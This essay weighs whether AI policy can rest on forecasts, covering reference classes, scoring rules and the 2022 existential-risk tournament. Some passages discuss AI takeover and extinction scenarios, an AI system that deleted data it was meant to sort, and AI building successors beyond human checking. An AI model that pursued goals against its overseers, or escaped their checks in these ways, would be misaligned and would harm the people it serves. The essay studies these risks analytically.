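# Whether to forecast AI developments, or to choose policies without relying on forecasts

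## What a forecast needs and what a decision needs

An AI forecast is a statement of how likely a development is, or when it will happen, that is precise enough to check later. Governments want such forecasts because a law can take years to pass and then stays in force for many more, and a power station or a school curriculum may take even longer. A government that sets AI policy today is therefore deciding largely about systems that do not exist yet, and nobody knows what those systems will be able to do in five years.

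One such decision is whether companies may publish the weights of their strongest models (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone download and run them. Publication helps researchers and small firms, but it cannot be undone. If the models of five years from now are only somewhat better office software, a ban will have held back researchers and small firms while preventing very little harm. If those models can help an amateur make a pathogen, allowing publication will look reckless. Waiting is also a choice, because companies keep publishing in the meantime. Knowing how likely each of these futures is would help, but people disagree about whether anyone can tell, and about what a government should do if nobody can.

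### Drawing a probability from past cases

Many everyday probabilities come from counting. To estimate the chance that a new customer will have an accident next year, a car insurer looks at similar drivers, say those in the same city, and works out what share of them had one last year. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases that the insurer treats as similar enough to the new one, and the share is the base rate. If 3,000 of 50,000 drivers had an accident, the base rate is 6%. The insurer can narrow the class by age or type of car, which will change the base rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and suggest that estimates might vary by about 20% with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate.

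Car insurance claims are among the easiest things to forecast. There are many drivers, road conditions change little from year to year, and the insurer learns within twelve months how accurate its forecast was. It doesn't need to be right about any one driver, as long as its averages hold across thousands of policies. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that predicting many cases at once makes it easier to choose a reference class, the group of similar cases on which a prediction is based, and that statistical tools can then limit the remaining problems. Those tools cannot settle the choice for a single case.

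In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn described the difficulty of applying statistics to a single case. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. These statistics can both be true, but they support opposite choices for an Englishman with tuberculosis, who belongs to both classes. This is the reference class problem. Any event has countless properties, each property puts it in a different class, and the classes have different base rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works if somebody has kept records of English people with tuberculosis in Madeira. Otherwise the patient still can't tell which statistic to use, and narrowing the class further doesn't help, because the narrowest class contains only him.

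Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises for forecasters who treat a probability as a personal degree of belief, as well as for those who define it as a frequency. He finds versions of it in all the main interpretations of probability. He thinks some variants of these interpretations escape the problem, but only by leaving it unclear why anyone should let a probability guide what they do. That is a serious drawback for a government that wants a forecast to guide its decisions.

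### Three classes for AI

AI is a single case, and people have proposed very different classes for it.

One candidate is general-purpose technologies, which are eventually used across nearly the whole economy. Electricity is the standard example. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made their big productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Anyone who puts AI in this class will expect very large effects that take decades to arrive.

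But comparing AI to electricity assumes that AI will succeed. Before the outcome is known, the natural comparison group also includes technologies that were promised but never arrived. Jeffrey Funk's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019), in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives examples. The US government had spent more than $30 billion on fusion research without getting any electricity from it. In 2001 the National Science Foundation forecast a nanotechnology market of $1 trillion by 2015; when Funk wrote, the market for the most hyped nanomaterials was far below $5 billion. The research firm Gartner publishes "hype cycle" charts, which trace a rise in excitement about a technology, then a slump and a recovery. The Economist estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the slump never recovered.

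A forecaster could use these base rates if it were clear in advance which technologies belong in the class. Funk's own list of overhyped technologies included solar cells, electric cars and AI, all of which have since spread widely. MIT's *Flipping Flops* (2026), a note on 25 years of "breakthrough technologies" lists in *MIT Technology Review*, likewise reports that some of the editors' picks changed the world and others failed.

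A third candidate is the set of past jumps in the growth rate of the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (first version 1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years while people hunted, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years under industry, which he thought was still taking over. Each jump made growth well over a hundred times faster. If another jump of that size came, the economy would double about every two weeks.

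That number rests on only two or three past jumps, and it depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's other model fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but put the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In his December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. The estimates of ancient output are also poor. One commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled such data himself, doubted that "fancy math" gave more insight than verbal argument. Even so, the past jumps give some reason to take the possibility of another seriously. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists the objection that growth of 30% a year lies far outside anything on record, but calls it strange to rule out another acceleration when growth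 has sped up so much before.

### How far the answer moves

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the same grant-maker, worked out how such choices affect a forecast. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), he estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Davidson's definition requires AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at no more than a human's cost. He deliberately ignored what AI could already do and based his estimate on the effort put into the field since it began in 1956, the fact that it had not yet produced AGI, and a starting guess drawn from a reference class.

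In the simplest version, each year of research counts as one attempt, and the chance of success in the first year is 1/N. Each failed year lowers the estimate, so after 64 failures the chance for the following year is 1/(N + 64). The chance of success at some point in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is then 16/(N + 79). The only unknown is N, which has to come from the reference class. The table applies this formula to Davidson's four classes.

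| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1/100, or on a stricter reading 1/300 | at most 9%, or 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 8% |
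| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

The row that Davidson considers most informative also has the widest spread, because the number depends on which technologies count as ambitious and how many of them succeeded. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson trusts them least, since proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. AI forecasters often face this problem, because the cases that are like AI have hardly any records. When Davidson also counted researchers and computing power, his central estimate rose to 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

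The gap is far wider for forecasts of catastrophe. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes that might bear on whether superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. They ranged from known natural hazards, such as asteroids, to what happened to other species after humans arrived. Depending on how he read and combined them, the probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff grants part of the complaint, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a person must believe to reach a high or a low figure. In his data, the high figures rely on the fate of other species, which is useful to know but doesn't tell a minister which figure to use.

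### Risk, uncertainty and what a decision takes in

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A car insurer faces risk, while a founder whose product resembles nothing on the market faces uncertainty. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* explains that Knight traced business profit to this second kind. In practice, the difference is a matter of degree. The uncertainty in a car accident is a little harder to measure than in a coin toss, and in wars and elections it is harder still. People disagree about where AI belongs on this scale.

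Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Two economists face it if they disagree about whether AI will raise wages and also about which model of the labour market to use to predict this. The philosopher Maria Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, sees similar uncertainty in decisions about AI in public services. Officials may not know which outcomes are possible, what their options are, or even where the problem begins and ends, because there is no agreed definition of AI. She doubts that time or new information will resolve this uncertainty. That seems too strong for factual questions, which she herself says more information might settle, but it is more convincing for disputes about values, since a forecast cannot determine how much privacy a country should trade for efficiency.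 Sokny Bun (2023), in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on New Zealand, adds the difficulty that a country's future with AI depends partly on what other governments and private companies decide.

A decision also needs a way to compare options, usually expected value, which is the average of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a retraining scheme that would fully prevent a $10 billion loss if AI displaced large numbers of office workers. At a 10% chance of displacement, doing nothing has an expected loss of $1 billion, which is less than the scheme costs, so the government should not fund it. At 30%, the expected loss is $3 billion and the scheme is worth funding. The choice depends on the probability of displacement, and such probabilities may be very hard to estimate for AI.

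The government can calculate regret without knowing the probability. Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. If the government pays for the scheme and the displacement never comes, its regret is the $2 billion it wasted. If it does nothing and the displacement comes, it loses $10 billion instead of $2 billion, so its regret is $8 billion. The government still has to identify the two futures and estimate the costs in each.

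### What the dispute is about

Arguments over AI forecasts often mix three separate questions. The first is whether anyone can forecast AI accurately enough to be useful, and track records are evidence on that. The second is whether governments may base public policy on such forecasts. An investor can act on a hunch, but a minister who bans a product owes an explanation to the people who lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as a basis for public policy, but not to using them in academic work or private decisions. The third question is whether a given decision needs a forecast at all. If one policy is best at every probability that anyone seriously defends, the parties don't need to agree on the probability.

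The subject of the forecast matters just as much. A forecast may concern what AI systems will be able to do, how AI will spread and change society, or whether it will cause a catastrophe. Abilities are probably the easiest to forecast, because test results arrive often enough for forecasters to soon learn whether they were right. Social effects are harder. Nordström, drawing on earlier work, notes that engineers can often foresee how a technology will improve, but almost nobody foresees its effects, as happened with the telephone and the internet. The kind of catastrophe people fear most has never happened, so it has no base rate of its own. Someone who predicts test scores well may also be no better than anyone else at predicting unemployment or extinction.

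Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide public policy. Defenders of forecasting answer that every policy rests on some guess about the future, and that a rough guess stated openly is better than a hidden one because others can criticise and correct it. A third group, which includes users of robust decision making, a method from the RAND research institute, would instead look for policies that do acceptably well whatever happens.

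## The case that AI forecasts are too unreliable for policy

People who worry about AI safety often cite a probability when making their case to governments, such as a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor looked for a justification for such estimates and found none they thought a government could use.

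Narayanan and Kapoor take their standard from political philosophy, treating it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. A minister who relies on a forecast to ban publishing model weights has to justify the ban to the researchers and small firms who lose by it, but can only pass on the forecaster's explanation.

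This premise puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons for thinking the estimates too high but leave aside reasons for thinking them too low. The premise is disputable, because a decision not to restrict can also harm people. If a published model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims would have as good a claim to an explanation as the firms do. A reader commenting under the essay makes the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.

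In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by reasoning from a trusted model of how the event would come about, or by asking people to trust his or her judgement.

### Past cases and models

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an event needs an exact precedent to be forecast. They quote the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had done that, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. They say the lack of a reference class of similar past events is a matter of degree, and that extinction by AI is much further from the historical record than anything Tetlock had in mind. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species (the source of Freitas-Groff's highest figures), the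 industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson replies that the components of such a catastrophe have precedents even if the whole does not.

Plentiful data may not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but titotal advises against taking this estimate very seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude, the extrapolation covers another seven, and a slight bend in the curve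 would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Data on deaths from AI are far scarcer and would only describe today's systems.

When there are too few past cases to base a forecast on, a reliable model can sometimes replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes works out that a thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. He can then calculate that the chance of catching the thief on a particular night is exactly two-thirds.

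They think something similar works for only one existential risk, asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, and they can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any observed. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and end farming worldwide. Like titotal's, this extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it concerns a purely physical system.

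An AI catastrophe would depend on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a model of these comparable to the models of asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and then making further assumptions about how much computation the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones behind asteroid forecasts. These estimates also leave out whether people would lose control of AGI once they had it.

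Another comment under the essay raises a problem that seems at least as serious for a minister. The asteroid figure describes what happens if nobody intervenes, so a government can compare it with the cost of a programme to deflect asteroids. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human action. Anyone estimating AI risk has to assume some amount of safety work, and companies do some of that anyway because customers want products that behave as intended. Two forecasters who both say 5% may be assuming quite different amounts of safety work.

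Even a good model can't be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, so forecasters would have to guess that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a risk assessment must allow for its own possible errors, and that this allowance often matters most for unlikely disasters.

### What forecasters said in 2022

The remaining basis for forecasts is judgement, and the most thorough attempt to collect it was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other risks, as well as superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for persuasive ones.

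One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the medians, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the quartiles.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters | indistinguishable from zero on the published graph | 0.38% | 1% |

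The median forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. Although both groups had spent months on the subject, the experts' upper quartile and the superforecasters' lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100.

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, finds this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence, and easier to explain if they were seeking to confirm what they already believed on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about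 AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Some participants gave a more practical explanation in comments on the announcement. They said that the work took longer than they expected, that feedback from team-mates could take more than a week, and that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated.

The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen once AGI arrived, and less about whether it would arrive. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, participants gave their estimates again on the assumption that AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered the survey.) With that assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about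 nine times without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor found very little quantitative modelling in the participants' written reasons. Participants suggested, for example, that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

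The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a survey described by titotal, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by AI, and they put it at 2%. In a follow-up, researchers gave participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it when the announcement appeared.

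### Whether a good record could help

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate can still point to a record of good ones. Such a record can be measured with a scoring rule, a formula that grades probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36, and higher scores are better.

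Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither the logarithmic score nor the Brier score can be used to identify a forecaster who overstates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. For F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

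F's and G's forecasts differ only when the true probability p is below G's floor ε, here 0.01, which is the case for a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, the gap is ε³/3, or about one part in three million. Under the logarithmic score, the average gap is about ε²/4, or one part in 40,000.

Luck can easily hide this tiny advantage of F's. Scores vary from question to question, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The average over N questions therefore has a typical error of √(0.1/N). For that error to be smaller than the gap, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, leaving out constants. With a floor of ε = 1%, that is a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

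However, those figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get luckier outcomes. Competitors in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G then give identical forecasts and receive identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so only the few questions on which they differ add noise to the comparison.

Take the Brier score on one of these shared questions. If the event doesn't happen, F beats G by ε² − p². If it does happen, F loses to G by about 2(ε − p), which is a much larger amount. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is still ε³/3, but its variance is now only about ε⁴/3. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the average lead must be about 1.64 times its typical error, which is the square root of the variance divided by N. This gives

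N ≈ 1.64² × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)² ≈ 8/ε².

Under the logarithmic score, the average lead and its variance are both about ε²/4, and the same steps give N ≈ 11/ε².

| Scoring rule | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million | about 11/ε², or 110,000 |
| Brier | about 1/ε⁶, or 1 trillion | about 8/ε², or 80,000 |

So roughly 10/ε² shared questions are enough, or about 100,000 for a floor of 1%. Counting the events shows why it still takes so many. Of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. Their average probability is 0.5%, so about five of them will happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. With many fewer questions, chance would easily hide the difference between five and ten. (With so few events the formula is itself only approximate.)

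This is at least a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, but still far more than any ordinary tournament provides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts and superforecasters on 38 resolved questions. The two groups did about equally well, which gives no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

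An organiser could do better by asking only about unlikely events, because other questions don't help tell F from G. About 1,000 questions would then be enough for a floor of 1%. Gross exaggeration could be detected with even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimates of rare events "empirically undetectable".

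Scoring forecasters on other rare events only catches those who exaggerate rare events in general. A forecaster might be excellent on earthquakes and coups but wrong by a factor of a thousand about AI, and no number of questions about earthquakes would reveal the error. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is very good at calling elections and then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens. A better scoring formula can't solve this problem, which seems to me the stronger half of their argument about track records.

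Forecasts about the distant future also take too long to check. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that slow feedback makes this format a poor fit for existential risk. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030, rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. On AI, forecasters with lower estimates tended to score better. According to Hadshar, the AI experts who scored in the top fifth of their group had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. But there were only five of them, and superforecasters scored better because they predicted one another well, which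 may only show that they belong to a small community whose members talk a lot.

### Reasons to expect high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high as well as unreliable. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine AI changing the world for the worse. They also say forecasting as a hobby overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk.

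The tournament supports the first suspicion better than the second. According to a passage from its report, quoted in the comments on the announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. There is little sign among the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates, that worried people are drawn to forecasting. Dropout may also have made the experts an unusual group. A commenter notes that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were more open to strange ideas than experts in general.

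Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring gives forecasters who are unsure of a small probability an incentive to report a number near the top of the range. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. This argument seems weaker to me than the rest of their case. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. This person gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is far above one in a million. But the average is also the right number for an expected value calculation, so a government that used it would not be overestimating the risk as this person sees it.

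Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about how policymakers interpret probability estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

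If policymakers weigh extinction risk by expected loss of life, even a small probability can dominate their decisions. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, before counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this reasoning could justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development, on the basis of a probability that no method supports. The difference between the tournament's two medians matters little here, since even the lower one, 0.38%, means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Disagreement matters more at the bottom of the range, where a one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Despite their different estimates, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers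 among existential risks.

### What they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Their objection is empirical, and they accept that better evidence could one day answer it, though they don't expect this soon. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want them to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, and they praise the tournament for doing so. They are much harsher about surveys that merely average AI researchers' opinions, which they think policymakers should ignore.

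They also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on ability tests or effects on the economy. Forecasters can build a relevant track record on these, and the policies they inform, such as preparing for job losses, tend to be less drastic, so the forecasts don't have to satisfy every reasonable person.

Milestones that are both clear and important are hard to find. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but they pointed out that the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, exam results don't show whether AI will replace workers. A question about how jobs will change would be more useful to a government, but it would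 be harder to define and settle.

As for what governments should do in the meantime, they favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

### An early warning in place of a probability

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about AI in more dramatic terms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described advanced AI as transformative and said they expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also expected people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and so to set the pace of social change. These are also forecasts, though without probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy views changed less. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute the same year, argued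 against exceptional measures such as restrictions on what companies may release.

Many forecasts of explosive progress rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and propose measuring how close AI is to it, as an early warning. Most existing tests use tasks on which success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly at those. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended research, where it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.

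*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes their first attempt at a better test. They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of one part of their budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan accepted that AI might overcome these weaknesses soon, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

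A test like this measures what AI can do now, so it avoids most of the objections to extinction estimates. But it can serve as a warning only if there is reason to think that passing it would make the world more dangerous. Narayanan gives a reason in the same note. As long as people still have to do part of the work, they have opportunities to check what AI is doing, and they could lose those opportunities if AI builds its own successors without them. He suggests that regulators should watch for this rather than for a given amount of computing power. Like the extinction estimates, though, his judgement can't rest on past cases, because this has never happened.

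## The case for forecasting without a reference class

Defenders of AI forecasts mostly accept that nothing in the past closely resembles advanced AI, but they don't think forecasters need a close precedent. They argue that people regularly put useful probabilities on unprecedented events, and that forecasters can make estimates about AI using methods a critic can check step by step.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

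The car insurer's 6% is a frequency, but a probability can also express a degree of belief. On that reading, someone who gives an event a 17% chance regards 17 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The price makes sense even if nothing like the event has happened before.

Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to events without a reference class in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His simplest argument is that words like "unlikely" are too vague. An engineer might call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but the same phrase would describe a Pluto landing by then, or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would need new physics. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% or a 25% chance of reaching Mars, and a space agency would plan differently for each.

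Alexander defends probabilities as precise as 23% against critics who say they imply more precision than anyone has. He cites studies of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. They find that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. If Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who acts on such numbers will do better in the long run than one who picks numbers at random.

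Numbers also make it easier to notice when a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid at 1%. The official also says that such an attack would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The attack alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, to the chance of extinction, ten times the official's total. At least one of the three numbers has to change. If the official had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead, the inconsistency would have been harder to spot.

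A series of estimates can also show how a situation is developing. In December 2021, users of Metaculus began forecasting whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

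This is a good answer to people who think a probability for a one-off event is meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that. The evidence for calibration also comes mostly from questions like the one about Ukraine, where news arrived daily and the answer came within months. Alexander himself says people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about Mars or impeachment.

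He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the forecaster knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask. A minister choosing between acting now and waiting for more research should ask, because ten more tosses could change the second estimate a lot but should hardly change the first.

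Alexander thinks someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it destroys the world at 50%, but that nobody is in that position. Everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world, which lowers the estimate, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which raises it. He leaves the size of each adjustment to judgement. Other defenders have tried to give that judgement more structure.

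### Splitting the event into parts

An unprecedented event may consist of parts that have precedents. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) splits extinction by AI into three parts: people build AI far more capable than themselves, its goals conflict with theirs, and humanity dies out as a result.

For the first part, he points to chess, Go and the many other narrow tasks at which machines already beat people. For the second, he cites an AI system that was supposed to sort data but deleted all of it because that was quickest, and the long history of employees and companies that don't do what their employers or owners want. For the third, he cites the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Since humans came to dominate the planet, the extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can estimate a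 probability for each part and multiply the probabilities.

Tokson gives no figures for the parts, so suppose they are 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. It reaches those extremes only if all three estimates are too low or all three are too high. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). But one person usually makes all three estimates, and someone who is pessimistic about technology in general is likely to put all of them too high.

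The multiplication also works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier parts have happened. Suppose very capable AI exists, and a forecaster thinks controlling it is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance that the AI's goals conflict with ours, and a 50% chance that a conflict leads to extinction. If it is easy, the chances are 10% and 2%. Someone who averages each chance over the two cases gets 50% and 26%, which multiply to 13%. The correct answer is 23%, because conflicting goals arise mostly in the hard case, where extinction is also much more likely. Dependence between the parts can also lower the answer. If early systems misbehaved visibly, companies might fix the problem or stop before building stronger ones.

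Another weakness is that these precedents show that something can happen but not how often. A list of AI systems that went wrong would give a base rate only if someone had also counted the systems that didn't. Freitas-Groff's highest figures also use the record of other species as their reference class, so the reference class problem remains, now in the third part. Tokson concedes that none of his examples matches the scenario, and replies that this is true of any new event.

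Splitting the question still helps people see where they disagree. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters differed mostly about what would follow AGI, so better evidence on when AGI will arrive would have done little to reduce their disagreement.

### Starting from almost nothing

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 builds on an idea from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% even after three days, which is far too confident. Laplace assumed that every possible value of the daily chance was equally likely at the start, which gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as dividing sunrises by days after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

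Every attempt to build AGI so far has failed. After n failed years, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year. But the rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

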